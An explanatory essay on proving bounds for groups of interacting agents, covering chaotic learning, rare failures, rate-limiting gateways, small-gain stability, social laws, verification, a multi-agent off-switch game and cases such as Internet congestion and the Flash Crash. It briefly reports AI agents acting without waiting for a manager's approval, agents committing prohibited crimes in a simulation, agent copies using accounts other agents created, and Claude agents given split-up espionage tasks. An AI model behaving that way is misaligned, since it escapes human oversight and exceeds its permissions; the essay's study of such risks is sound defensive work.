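*T* = ln(*E*/*e*₀) / *L*

Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely divides *e*₀ by 1,000 and lengthens the forecast by ln(1,000)/*L*, or about 6.9/*L*. If errors double every hour, that is about ten extra hours, and another thousandfold improvement adds only about ten more.

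Learning can cause chaos even without the delayed information that caused it in the earlier models of shared servers. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, simulated players who repeat the same game and keep a score for each possible action. After every round, a player reduces all its scores by a fraction α and adds to each what that action would have earned on average, given how the others are currently choosing. A parameter β sets how strongly the player then favours actions with higher scores. Sanders and colleagues drew the payoffs at random and kept them fixed throughout each game.

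When players forgot quickly or responded weakly, their strategies settled on a single equilibrium. When they had long memories and competing interests, their strategies usually moved chaotically, and the probability of choosing a particular action could vary over time by a factor of up to 10²⁰. Calm periods alternated with volatile ones, and some apparently chaotic runs suddenly settled after a long time. When players had long memories and largely common interests, their strategies settled at one of several equilibria, depending on where they started.

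More players made a single equilibrium less likely. If the players' payoffs are unrelated to one another and each has very many actions, the theory gives a simple condition for *p* players to settle:

α/β > √(e(*p* − 1))

Here e is the constant 2.718…. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 52 for a thousand. To remain stable, a group of a thousand players would have to forget roughly 32 times as fast as a pair, if both groups respond equally strongly to payoffs. When payoffs conflict, the unstable region also grows without limit as players join.

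For large groups, this evidence is mainly theoretical. Payoff tables grow so fast as players are added that Sanders and colleagues could compare theory with simulation only for games of two to five players. In the five-player games, each player had only four actions, and theory and simulation agreed less closely than in the two-player games. The model's payoffs are also random, so they lack the structure of many real systems, such as a server that slows down for everyone with each extra user. Its players update numerical scores after each round, which most AI agents do not do. The result gives reason to doubt that a large group of competing learners will settle down by itself, but an operator cannot use it to predict whether a particular group will.

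Sanders and colleagues studied typical games, while *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) examines what is possible in some game. It shows that for any system that changes smoothly within a region shaped like a set of probabilities, there is a game in which the replicator dynamic imitates that system to any desired accuracy for any chosen length of time. A general theory of learning in games would therefore have to be a general theory of smoothly changing systems. However, a game that imitates a complicated system may need a great many strategies.

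Chaos does not always take many strategies, however. Andrade and colleagues constructed a game with 11 in which learning reproduces the Lorenz system, a famous example of chaos from 1963:

*x*′ = 10(*y* − *x*)
*y*′ = *x*(28 − *z*) − *y*
*z*′ = *xy* − (8/3)*z*

The learners in this game still do well by a common standard, because over time their average payoff becomes at least as good as that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. An operator who looked only at such averages would see no sign of the chaos.

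### Failures too rare to have been seen

Simulations can also miss a failure simply because it is rare. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 simulations without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. A system that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 about once in 20 attempts, and one that fails 0.5% of the time would pass more than once in five. If each simulation represents a day, a 1% failure rate means three or four failures a year. Even if none of Anthropic's 120 runs per model with three conflicting agents had involved sabotage, the true rate of sabotage could have been as high as about 2.5%.

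The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If three hundred simulations share one wrong assumption about the agents, the same failure can be absent from all of them. New kinds of agents may also join an open system at any time, and trials without failures in the old population provide little evidence about how the new one will behave.

An operator who knows how a failure happens can estimate its rate with fewer observations by estimating the probability of each step separately. Suppose the fare service can fail only after an unusually large burst, its records show such bursts on one day in 1,000, and one in ten simulations that start with a burst ends in failure. The failure rate is then about one day in 10,000. The operator would need about 30,000 days without a failure, or 82 years, to show by direct observation alone that failures are no more common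 than that. The estimate from separate steps is valid only if the service cannot fail in any other way, so it depends on understanding the system.

The size of failures matters as well as their frequency. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. If the chance that an event is larger than *s* is *s*^(−1.1) for every *s* above 1, the largest 1/300 of events account for about 60% of the expected damage. But a sample of 300 events has a 37% chance of containing none that large, in which case its average will be far too low.

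In such a system, the largest event so far is a poor guide to the size of the next record. A new record is more than twice the old one 47% of the time and more than ten times the old one 8% of the time. If event sizes instead followed an exponential distribution, whose tail falls off much faster, a new record after 300 events would be more than twice the old one only about once in 300 cases.

Cascade sizes can have heavy tails when each affected agent triggers an average of close to one other agent, which is the tipping point. Limiting the size of a cascade makes the expected damage much easier to estimate. If a failure can affect at most 100 agents and no failure occurs in 300 independent simulations, the expected damage is at most about one agent per run, with 95% confidence.

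### Predicting a path or proving a range

Bounding a group of agents requires a reason why some variable will stay within a range, not a forecast of what the agents will do at each moment. In the Lorenz system, for example, forecast errors grow exponentially at a rate of about 0.9 per unit of time, so a thousandfold improvement in measurement extends a forecast by less than eight units. Yet we can prove that the system never leaves a certain region.

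Let *D* be the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38), so *D* = *x*² + *y*² + (*z* − 38)². Working out how *D* changes under the three equations, the terms that contain products of different variables cancel, which leaves

*D*′ = 2 × [963 − 10*x*² − *y*² − (8/3)(*z* − 19)²]

with 963 rounded. At any point 40 or more units from (0, 0, 38), the bracket is negative and the distance shrinks. A path that starts inside a ball of radius 40 can therefore never leave it, and one that starts outside moves towards it. The calculation works without a forecast, because it only has to show which way the system moves at the edge. The strategies in Andrade and colleagues' 11-strategy game are confined to a corresponding region, although their movements within it are chaotic.

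Predicting the range of states a system can reach is not always easier than predicting its exact path. Andrade and colleagues proved that it can be undecidable whether learning ever reaches a given set of states. But their theorem concerns a method that must answer correctly for every starting point and every set, while an operator needs only one convincing argument for one system, and can change the system if the argument fails. For example, if the number of assistants is fixed, capping each one's requests limits the total, even if their behaviour is chaotic or irreducible. This argument also covers rare events that no simulation has produced, provided that nothing can get around the cap.

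A proved range can still be too wide to be useful. For example, a calculation can prove that every path of the Lorenz system ends up inside a certain ball, but the long-run paths occupy only part of that ball. If a dangerous state lay in the unoccupied part, the calculation could not rule it out. The operator would then need either a tighter bound or a limit that changes how the system moves.

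## Which bounds can be proved without predicting what the agents will do?

Some limits hold whatever the agents do, because a program outside the agents enforces them. Suppose a gateway in front of the fare service keeps a bucket of tokens for each assistant. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second until it is full. Every request that the gateway lets through costs one token, and an assistant with an empty bucket has to wait. In *t* seconds, an assistant can spend at most the *b* tokens it may have had at the start and the *rt* tokens that arrived since. *N* assistants together can therefore get at most

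*N*(*rt* + *b*)

requests through. The proof uses an invariant, a statement about the system that stays true whatever the agents do. Here the invariant is that no bucket ever holds fewer than zero tokens.

### Limits on each agent and on the total

If 10,000 assistants each receive two tokens a second and can store 20, they can make at most 10,000 × (2 × 60 + 20), or 1.4 million, requests in one minute. If the service can handle only 900,000 requests a minute, the assistants can overwhelm it even when each obeys its limit. The same limit would be safe for at most 6,428 assistants.

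Halving the refill rate to one token a second lowers the maximum to 800,000 requests a minute, below the 900,000 the service can handle. But if all the assistants have full buckets, they can send 200,000 requests at once, and the service handles only 15,000 a second. If it queues the rest while the assistants keep sending 10,000 a second, the queue takes 40 seconds to clear. Agents that run on the same model and schedule could easily cause such a burst, so the operator has to check the bound over short periods as well as long ones.

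A single bucket for all the assistants solves this problem. If it gains 14,000 tokens a second and holds at most 60,000, no more than 900,000 requests get through in any minute, however many assistants there are. The queue never exceeds 60,000 requests, which is four seconds of work.

A cap on total requests does not determine which agents get served. If the gateway picks requests at random, an agent that sends as many requests as all the others combined will get about half the places. Limits on each agent can divide the service more fairly, but only if the gateway can tell which requests come from the same agent. Otherwise, an agent with 50 accounts gets 50 separate allowances.

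An account may not show which agent is using it. Anderson reports that in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described cybersecurity tests in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Limiting how fast accounts can be created helps only for a while. If ten can be opened every second, there are 36,000 more after an hour, and if each is allowed two requests a second, together they can send 72,000 a second. The cap on total requests still protects the service, but honest users may get almost nothing.

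Both kinds of limit cap only the number of requests that pass the gateway. Refused requests still reach the gateway, which needs enough capacity to refuse them. A limit on the number of requests also doesn't limit their effects, since a single permitted request could delete a database.

### When agents react to one another

The token argument works because requests add up. Prices and bids are more complicated because each agent's choice can change what the others choose. Control theory offers a bound for such cases that requires only an upper limit on how strongly each part of the system reacts to each other part.

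Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, consider a network of parts that are each stable on their own. A part that nobody disturbs returns to its resting state. While others disturb it, its deviation from that state stays within a limit that depends on the size of the disturbances. In the linear case, the limit has the form

deviation of part *i* ≤ fading effect of its starting state + sum over all *j* of *g*ᵢⱼ × (largest deviation of part *j*) + effect of outside events

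where *g*ᵢⱼ is the gain from part *j* to part *i*. Dashkovskiy and colleagues prove that the whole network is stable in the same sense if the spectral radius of the table of gains is below 1. The spectral radius is roughly the factor by which each further pass through the network multiplies a disturbance, once it has gone round many times. If the factor is below 1, the echoes shrink and their sum is finite.

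Suppose that *n* agents bid in repeated auctions, and that each has a usual bid. When one agent raises its bid by a dollar, every other agent raises its own by at most *g* dollars in response. Let *d* be the largest deviation that outside events and starting bids could cause if the agents ignored one another, and let *s* be the largest deviation that occurs when they do react. Each agent has *n* − 1 others to react to, so

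*s* ≤ *d* + *g*(*n* − 1)*s*, and therefore *s* ≤ *d* / (1 − *g*(*n* − 1))

as long as *g*(*n* − 1) is below 1. With a gain of one cent per dollar, 100 agents pass because 0.01 × 99 is 0.99. With 102 agents the product is 1.01, and the guarantee is gone.

A group that passes the test can still deviate far from its original course. The formula allows deviations 100 times as large as the original disturbance for 100 agents, but only twice as large for 51. An operator who wants a useful range therefore has to stay well below the limit, especially in an open system, where two new agents can be enough to cross it.

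The operator can also restrict which agents react to which. If each agent sees the bids of at most 50 others, the product is at most 0.5 however many agents join, and deviations are at most twice the original disturbance. If the agents form a chain in which each influences only the next, the network is stable for any gains, because no disturbance can return to where it began. A disturbance can still grow as it moves down the chain. With a gain of 3 at each of ten links, a one-dollar change at the start can become $59,049 at the end.

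The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still be stable. The reason is that gains measure only the size of a reaction and ignore its direction. Take two parts with deviations *x* and *y*:

*x*′ = −*x* + 2*y*
*y*′ = −*y* − 2*x*

Each part reacts to the other with a gain of 2, so the product of the gains is 4, while the condition for two parts requires it to be below 1. Yet *x*² + *y*² always shrinks, at a rate of twice its current value, because one part follows the other while the other opposes it. This harmless pair would therefore fail a test based on gains alone.

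When gains vary with the size of the disturbance, keeping them below 1 is not enough to guarantee a bound. Dashkovskiy and colleagues construct two parts that each respond to a deviation *s* in the other with *s*(1 − e^(−*s*)). This response is always less than *s*, but the difference becomes tiny when *s* is large. A constant outside push of about 0.00045 can then hold both parts at a deviation of 10, and a push of about 0.00000004 can hold them at 20. The theorem requires an extra margin to rule out such cases.

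These gains are hard to certify for agents driven by language models. The theorem requires a maximum that holds in every situation, while experiments measure average responses in the situations tested. It is also unclear how to measure the size of a message, since two messages that differ by one word may have very different effects.

A gateway could enforce a maximum gain instead. In the auction, it could reject any bid whose distance from the agent's usual bid exceeds a fixed allowance plus 1% of the other agents' combined distances. This rule guarantees the inequality above, with the allowance as *d*, so nobody has to study the language model. However, the gateway would also block large changes that are justified, such as when an agent learns something that the others do not know.

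### Rules of the road

Designers can sometimes prevent conflict by giving agents rules to follow from the start. In the early 1990s, a project at Stanford planned to fill a new building with about 100 mobile robots, which members of the department would program separately. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) use this project to show why central control and negotiation would not work well. No single programmer could control all the robots, and robots that negotiated at every encounter might do little else.

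One proposal is social laws, which are rules that designers fix in advance. Every programmer obeys them and can assume that the others do too. If all robots keep to the right of a path, for example, no two can collide head-on, and nobody has to know where any robot is going.

Shoham and Tennenholtz work out such laws for an *n* by *n* grid. The simplest law keeps all robots moving along one fixed loop that passes through every cell. It prevents collisions even if the robots have no sensors, but it is inefficient. On a 100 by 100 grid, a robot has to take 9,999 steps to reach the cell just behind it.

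A better law assumes that robots can see the cells next to them. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, with alternate rows running left and right and alternate columns running up and down. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. Inside the blocks between the streets, robots follow a prescribed route and sometimes have to wait. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that no robots collide and that a trip that would take *n* steps on an empty grid takes at most about 3*n*, provided that there are few robots compared with the length of the grid's side. For more crowded grids, they describe a stricter circuit on which a robot reaches any single target within 4*s* steps, where *s* is the length of the grid's side. That is 400 steps on the 100 by 100 grid, although a robot with several errands may have to go round more than once.

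A ban on all movement would also prevent collisions, so the formal definition has to include the agents' goals. The designers first list the states an agent may need to reach, such as each loading bay in a warehouse. A law is useful if an agent in any listed state has a permitted plan that is certain to reach any other listed state, whatever the other agents do within the law. Each additional prohibition makes the other agents more predictable but also removes some of the agent's own options.

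Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is, in general, NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A prohibition that makes one plan possible may block another. If a law can allow or forbid each of 60 actions, there are about 10¹⁸ possible laws.

The search becomes manageable under some restrictions, for example when an agent's state consists of a few separate components, such as its position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component. Designers also have to solve the problem only once if the agents stay the same, and they may spot a good rule, such as keeping right, without any search. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) look for useful laws with as few constraints as possible, so that agents have more freedom to adapt when their abilities or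 goals change.

All of these guarantees assume that every agent obeys. Shoham and Tennenholtz leave open how much damage a disobedient agent could do. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when agents have different designers, some may find it irrational to follow a law. A rule to keep right is easy to sustain, because a driver who keeps left while everyone else keeps right will crash. A rule that fare assistants may retry only once is harder to sustain, because an assistant that breaks it will probably get its fare sooner.

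Telling a language model about a law does not ensure that it will obey either. In *Emergence World*, agents in four of the five towns committed crimes the rules prohibited. A social law for such agents is much more reliable if the shared system blocks forbidden actions, as a gateway blocks excess requests.

### Proofs for any number of agents

Model checking can show a designer whether any sequence of actions that the rules permit, however rare, leads to trouble. A program searches all the states that the system can reach. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) report in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* that the better tools can handle about 10¹⁵ states and more. A system of 15 agents with ten states each can already have that many. Checking a group of 15 also proves nothing about a group of 16, which is a serious gap if agents can join at any time.

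Parameterised verification is the attempt to prove that a property holds for every number of agents. Kouvaros and Lomuscio note that this problem is undecidable in general, even though each group on its own is finite. Simple agents in a row can each store one cell of a computer's memory and exchange information with their neighbours, so a row of *n* agents can run any program that needs no more than *n* cells. Deciding whether some row, however long, ever reaches a "finished" state therefore amounts to solving the halting problem.

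Kouvaros and Lomuscio get around this for restricted kinds of agents by looking for a cutoff, a number of agents such that if a property holds for a group of that size, it also holds for every larger group. Their agents are all copies of one template with a finite number of states. At each step, either one agent acts alone or all the agents take the same action.

A cutoff can exist because, apart from pauses, everything that can happen to two agents in a crowd of 1,000 can also happen to two agents by themselves. When one of the other 998 acts alone, nothing changes for these two, and when all 1,000 act together, the two perform an action they could also have performed as a pair. So if two agents by themselves can never collide, no two agents in the crowd can collide. The argument fails for properties that depend on what happens at the very next step, because a pause can change whether they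 hold, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio exclude such properties.

One example is a robot on a track whose position sensor may be wrong by one place in either direction. The robot has to stop in a target zone that runs from position 2 to position 4. It will do this if it halts as soon as its sensor shows 3 or more, because that happens at position 2 at the earliest and position 4 at the latest. With many robots, a designer may want to check a statement about every pair, such as whether a robot that has halted knows that the others are in the target zone.

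These proofs can apply to AI agents because the template specifies only which actions an agent may take in each state, so the proof covers every choice a language model could make among those actions. Suppose a code repository accepts changes only from the agent that holds a lock, and hands over the lock only after the previous holder has released it. Then two agents can never change the code at the same time, however they reason. But an agent that never releases the lock can stop all work without violating this property.

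The restrictions also exclude many important cases, because agents in this class cannot react to how many others are doing something. The fare service is excluded because whether an assistant gets a refusal depends on the total number of requests.

*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a method that uses a solver for logical constraints to check that a group of agents cannot reach an unsafe state, however large the group is. One of its examples is a swarm of robots that attacks a position defended by a robot cannon. The method always reaches an answer only under certain assumptions about the agents.

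### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Testing each agent separately is enough to show that a group has a safety property if the property concerns what each agent is able to do, whatever the others do. For example, if each agent can write only to its own folder, the group cannot write outside those folders. Separate tests are not enough if the property depends on how an agent chooses to behave and that choice depends on the other agents.

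Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show this for corrigibility, which is an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and shut it down. They build on a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an agent can act at once, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. The agent does not know how valuable the action is to the person, and waiting lets the person stop a harmful action. If the agent believes that the person never makes mistakes, waiting is always at least as good for it as the other two options.

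In the version with an error-prone person, the person approves an action of value *u* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*u*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. Suppose the agent's belief about *u* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent is willing to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

An agent that is very sure of the value learns little from the person and risks more from a mistake, so it stops waiting for the person.

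In their main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop both. If both campaigns run, they share a budget and are together worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. The standard deviation and β are both 1, so an agent on its own waits if it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5, as both agents do here.

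Together, however, they both act without asking. The table shows what the first agent expects from each of its options.

| First agent's choice | If the second acts | If the second waits | If the second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Switch off | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

Waiting is best for the first agent only if the second agent is off. Otherwise, waiting lets the manager run only the second campaign, which the first agent considers harmful. By acting, the first agent ensures that its own campaign runs too. The second agent prefers to wait if the first waits, but acts if the first acts. The only stable outcome, in which neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone, is that both act. Both expect this to be worse than if both had waited.

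When an agent's partner acts, Agrawal and colleagues test the agent using the marginal contribution of its action, which is the value of both actions minus the value of the partner's action alone. For the first agent, this is 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns. It has a mean of 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. With that variance, the agent would wait only if the mean were at most 0.16, so it does not wait. Sharing the budget makes the agent less uncertain about what its action adds, and the other campaign's poor prospects give it more reason to act.

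The result also holds when the agents are further below the limit of 0.5. Suppose each agent expects +μ from its own campaign and −μ from the other's. By the same formula, if its partner acts, the first agent does best to act whenever μ is above 0.2, and the second whenever μ is above 0.3. Both agents still pass the individual test for μ up to 0.5.

Corrigibility carries over to the group when the value of both actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. The partner's contribution then cancels out, and each agent faces the same decision as it would alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents. But a small departure from that sum can break the guarantee. An agent that expects a value of 0.4 waits when alone, but stops waiting if acting together adds 0.15, because 0.55 is above the limit.

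An earlier version of the paper has a simpler example, in which two countries' AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait, each gets 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one waits, it gets 2 and the other gets 4. Each system therefore does best by making the same choice it expects the other to make. Agrawal and colleagues count such a group as incorrigible, because both systems acting is a stable outcome even though each would get more if both waited. Testing either system alone could not show which outcome to expect.

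These are small theoretical models. The agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, and have fixed beliefs, which they know about each other. Real agents might agree to wait, or learn that their pessimism about the other campaign was wrong. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure for several other ways of combining values, so it does not require a special formula. They have no data on how often it occurs in deployed systems.

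In the example, the agents can act without asking only because they can override the manager's switch, so a possible remedy is to remove that ability. If the advertising system launched a campaign only after the manager approved it, neither agent could act first, whatever it believed about the other. The group's safety would then depend on the access controls, and the operator would no longer have to predict whether the agents would choose to wait.

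Access controls are less helpful when every step looks harmless. According to Anderson, the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude split a cyber-espionage campaign into innocent-looking tasks and gave these to other Claude agents. Each agent's refusal to do obviously harmful work was little protection, because the harm was visible only when the tasks were combined. To prove a bound on such harm, someone would first have to define the harm using quantities or states that a system outside the agents can observe.

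The methods differ most in what they take for granted.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What it leaves unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit for each agent | No agent gets more than *rt* + *b* requests through in *t* seconds | Reliable identities and a gateway that agents cannot bypass | The total, if the number of agents can grow |
| Cap on the total | The accepted load stays within capacity for any number of agents | A gateway that agents cannot bypass and that can cope with refused requests | Who gets served and what each request does |
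| Small-gain condition | Deviations stay in proportion to the disturbances that cause them | A proven maximum for how strongly each agent reacts to each other agent | The size of the outside disturbances |
| Social law | Agents avoid a specified kind of conflict and can still reach their goals | Every agent obeys, and designers can find a suitable law | Damage by agents that disobey, and conflicts that the designers left out |
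| Verification with a cutoff | A specified property holds for any number of agents | Copies of one finite-state template that interact in restricted ways | Behaviour that depends on totals, and any action missing from the model |
| Testing each agent's corrigibility | The group also waits for approval | The value of joint actions is exactly the sum of their separate values | Groups in which one agent's action changes the value of another's |

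## When have limits on interaction stabilised working systems?

A gateway can enforce a limit because every request has to pass through it. When the Internet first became overloaded in the 1980s, no gateway kept track of how much each computer was sending. Engineers instead changed the software on the sending computers so that they would slow down by themselves.

### Senders that slow down

In October 1986, data transfer between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40, an 800-fold drop. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes this as the first of a series of "congestion collapses".

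Computers send data over the Internet in small packets. The receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive, and if no acknowledgement arrives before a timer runs out, the sender assumes the packet is lost and sends it again. On a busy network, packets take longer to arrive and their travel times vary more. According to Jacobson, the recommended timer setting could cope only with loads up to 30% of the network's capacity. Above that, computers also re-sent packets that were merely late, and the unnecessary copies slowed the network further, as the fare assistants' retries do. The Arpanet, a part of the early Internet, was running at 75% of capacity during one of the collapses.

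Jacobson and his colleague Mike Karels made the timer allow for variation in travel times, which got rid of nearly all the unnecessary copies. They also limited each sender's window, the number of packets it may have in transit. A sender starts with a window of one packet and doubles it every round trip. The sender treats a missing packet as a sign of congestion, because packets rarely went missing for any other reason. It cuts the window to one packet, doubles it every round trip until it reaches half its old size, and then adds about one packet per round trip. After a loss at a window of 32, for example, the window would be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 17, 18 and so on until the next loss.

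The sharp cut follows from a simple model of a queue in the network. If *L*ᵢ is the average length of the queue in interval *i*, *N* is the new traffic, and γ measures how much of the previous queue carries over, including any copies it causes, then

*L*ᵢ = *N* + γ*L*ᵢ₋₁

When γ is 0.5, the queue settles at 2*N*. When γ is 1.2, it grows by more than 20% per interval, or over sixfold in ten intervals. Jacobson argues that the network recovers only if senders cut back at least as fast as the queue grows, so they have to reduce the window by a constant factor instead of a fixed amount. Increases have to be small because a queue builds up easily and clears slowly. He doesn't prove that his rules are the best ones, and he calls one of his reasons for halving the window "handwaving".

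To test the rule, he had four pairs of computers each transfer a megabyte over the same slow link. Any two transfers could overflow the link's queue.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Packets sent again | 4,000 of 11,000 | 89 of 8,281 |
| Speed of the four transfers (kilobytes per second) | 8, 5, 5 and 0.5 | 8, 8, 4.5 and 4.5 |
| Share of the link's capacity that carried useful data | About 75% | Nearly all, once the transfers were under way |

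Under the rule, the senders went through about 20 seconds of shrinking swings before reaching the right window sizes. The rule also left some transfers slower than others, because two of the receivers ran older software that acknowledged packets in batches. Jacobson chose the conditions to produce congestion, though he notes that they were close to common practice. For the wider Internet, he had his own measurements and reports from testers, but no controlled comparison.

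The rule protects the network only if most senders follow it, and a sender gains by breaking it. Suppose a link and its queue hold 40 packets and two senders each have a window of 20. If both halve their windows whenever the queue overflows, they continue to share the link equally. If one ignores the losses and keeps adding a packet per round trip, the windows are 25 and 15 at the next overflow, then 28.75 and 11.25 at the one after. The sender that follows the rule loses a quarter of its window each time and has about one packet left after ten overflows. The link still works because one sender halves its window. When neither does, the result is like Jacobson's test without the rule, in which the senders together sent 25% more than the link could carry.

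It was easy to get computers to follow the rule in 1988 because it came with the networking software of Berkeley Unix, a widely used operating system, and most users had no reason to change it. Jacobson did not want to rely on this forever, so he planned for gateways to drop packets before their queues filled, in a way that would make a computer sending more than its share lose most of its packets. He argued that only the gateways had enough information to divide capacity fairly.

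### Turning requests away at random

*Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2008) proposes a limit to address the swings in load that arise when agents choose between servers using old information. Each server rejects new requests at random, with a probability proportional to its current load, and a rejected agent tries the other server. The busier server therefore turns more agents away, even when their old information makes it look like the better choice. The design was inspired by a scheme for sharing router capacity, but needs less cooperation from the senders.

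They tested the idea only in simulation, so their result is weaker evidence about working systems than Internet congestion control is. Twenty agents repeatedly sent tasks to whichever of two servers seemed to have the shorter queue. A message took 20 time units to travel, a task took another 20, and each agent paused for about 40 units between tasks. The table shows the mean time to complete a task over 100 runs, with the standard deviation and the share of requests rejected.

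| Age of the load information | No rejection | Constant use of random rejection | Selective use of random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 ± 4 (0%) | 160 ± 6 (33%) | 160 ± 4 (0%) |
| 50 | 160 ± 7 (0%) | 160 ± 6 (34%) | 160 ± 6 (29%) |
| 100 | 167 ± 8 (0%) | 161 ± 6 (35%) | 161 ± 6 (33%) |

With the longest delay, random rejection cut the mean from 167 to 161, which was almost as low as it could go. Two constantly busy servers together finish a task every 10 units, so each of the 20 agents can complete one every 200 units. The agent's pause takes up about 40 of those, which leaves a minimum of about 160. The swings had left servers idle some of the time, and rejection recovered most of that lost capacity.

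The benefit was larger in a second scenario, in which each server had 15 places of decreasing quality, like the seats in a cinema. A delay of 100 lowered the average quality of the places agents received from 9.6 to 7.6, and random rejection restored it to 9.6. But the servers rejected 66% of requests, and the agents completed 300 tasks instead of 331.

Metzler, Klein and Bar-Yam, in *Efficiency through disinformation*, calculated how much rejection helps. If both servers are always busy, the difference between their queues swings between −2*D* and 2*D*, where *D* is the age of the information measured in task times. If each server rejects a fixed share *r* of requests, the swings shrink to

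2*D* × (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

Rejecting a third of requests halves the swings. Rejecting 90% reduces them to about 5% of their original size, but each request is then rejected nine times on average. Heavy rejection also stops the load from adjusting to real differences between the servers. If one server is twice as fast as the other, it should handle two thirds of the requests, but it can't once more than half of requests are rejected. If the swings are already small, the added randomness can do more harm than good.

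Rejecting requests in proportion to load suppresses the swings better than rejecting them at a fixed rate, but the operator has to know roughly how many agents there are, and the operator of an open system may not. If the two servers reject too readily for the number of agents, both keep short queues and turn the remaining agents away.

Klein and colleagues' selective version avoids most of this drawback when there are no swings to suppress. Every 20 time units, each server records its load and runs a spectral analysis of its last 30 records, which breaks them down into regular waves and measures the strength of each. If a wave exceeds a threshold, which Klein and colleagues set by trial, the server starts rejecting requests. It also compares its load with the other server's. If both loads rise and fall together, total demand is changing and rejection would not help, but if one rises as the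 other falls, agents are moving back and forth between the servers. In the simulations, this check prevented false alarms.

This suits an open system because the servers need only records of load, and nobody has to inspect or redesign the agents. *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019) examines telling customers how fast each queue is growing or shrinking as well as how long it is, which also leaves the agents unchanged. With the right weight on the extra information, the queues stay stable at longer delays, but a badly chosen weight makes things worse.

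How well random rejection works depends on how agents react to a refusal. Klein and colleagues' agents sent one new request for each one rejected. If each rejection instead led to three new requests, as with the fare assistants, and a server rejected a third of all requests, every request would produce one more on average and the retries would never die out. Klein and colleagues had not yet tested the selective version with more than two servers.

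### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The third case, the Flash Crash, happened in a real market. The Dow Jones index of large US companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. According to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), no economic news could explain this.

The market for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had an automatic pause. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010) describes what happened there. Duffy chaired CME Group, which runs the market, so he had an interest in showing that it had worked well.

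Shortly before 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, the price fell by 12.75 points in about half a second. Part of the fall came from a cascade of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price drops to a certain level. A stop order for 150 contracts at 1,062 pushed the price down to 1,060.25. This triggered more stop orders, which took the price to 1,059, where another order for 150 contracts pushed it to 1,056. Further stop orders would have followed, but CME's software pauses the market when triggered stop orders would move the price too far, and in this market the threshold was six points. No trades took place for five seconds, though traders could still enter most kinds of order and change or cancel existing ones. The market reopened at 1,056.75 and climbed to 1,097 within three minutes.

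The five-second pause caused little disruption. Traders traded about 1.6 million contracts in that hour, or about 2,200 every five seconds on average. CME did not cancel any of the day's trades.

The trigger for the fall is disputed. The official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and share regulators (the CFTC and SEC), attributed the crash to a trading program, as reported in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Waddell & Reed, an asset manager that had sold E-mini contracts that day, denied that its trades had been disruptive. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it pointed out that the price had risen during part of its selling. An analysis of E-mini trading records, also called *The Flash Crash*, found that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and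 sell within fractions of a second, had traded as they did on the preceding days and had not caused the crash, although many people blamed them.

The CFTC later accused a trader, Navinder Sarao, of placing large sell orders he never meant to complete. Its complaint, quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, said these orders "directly contributed" to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues consider it "highly unlikely" that his orders caused the crash. FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* reports that their model supports the official account and shows that the market becomes unstable when few orders are available to trade against.

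CME needed to know in advance only that stop orders can trigger one another, because the pause interrupts such a chain whoever starts it. The pause almost certainly broke the chain on 6 May, because the next stop orders were about to execute.

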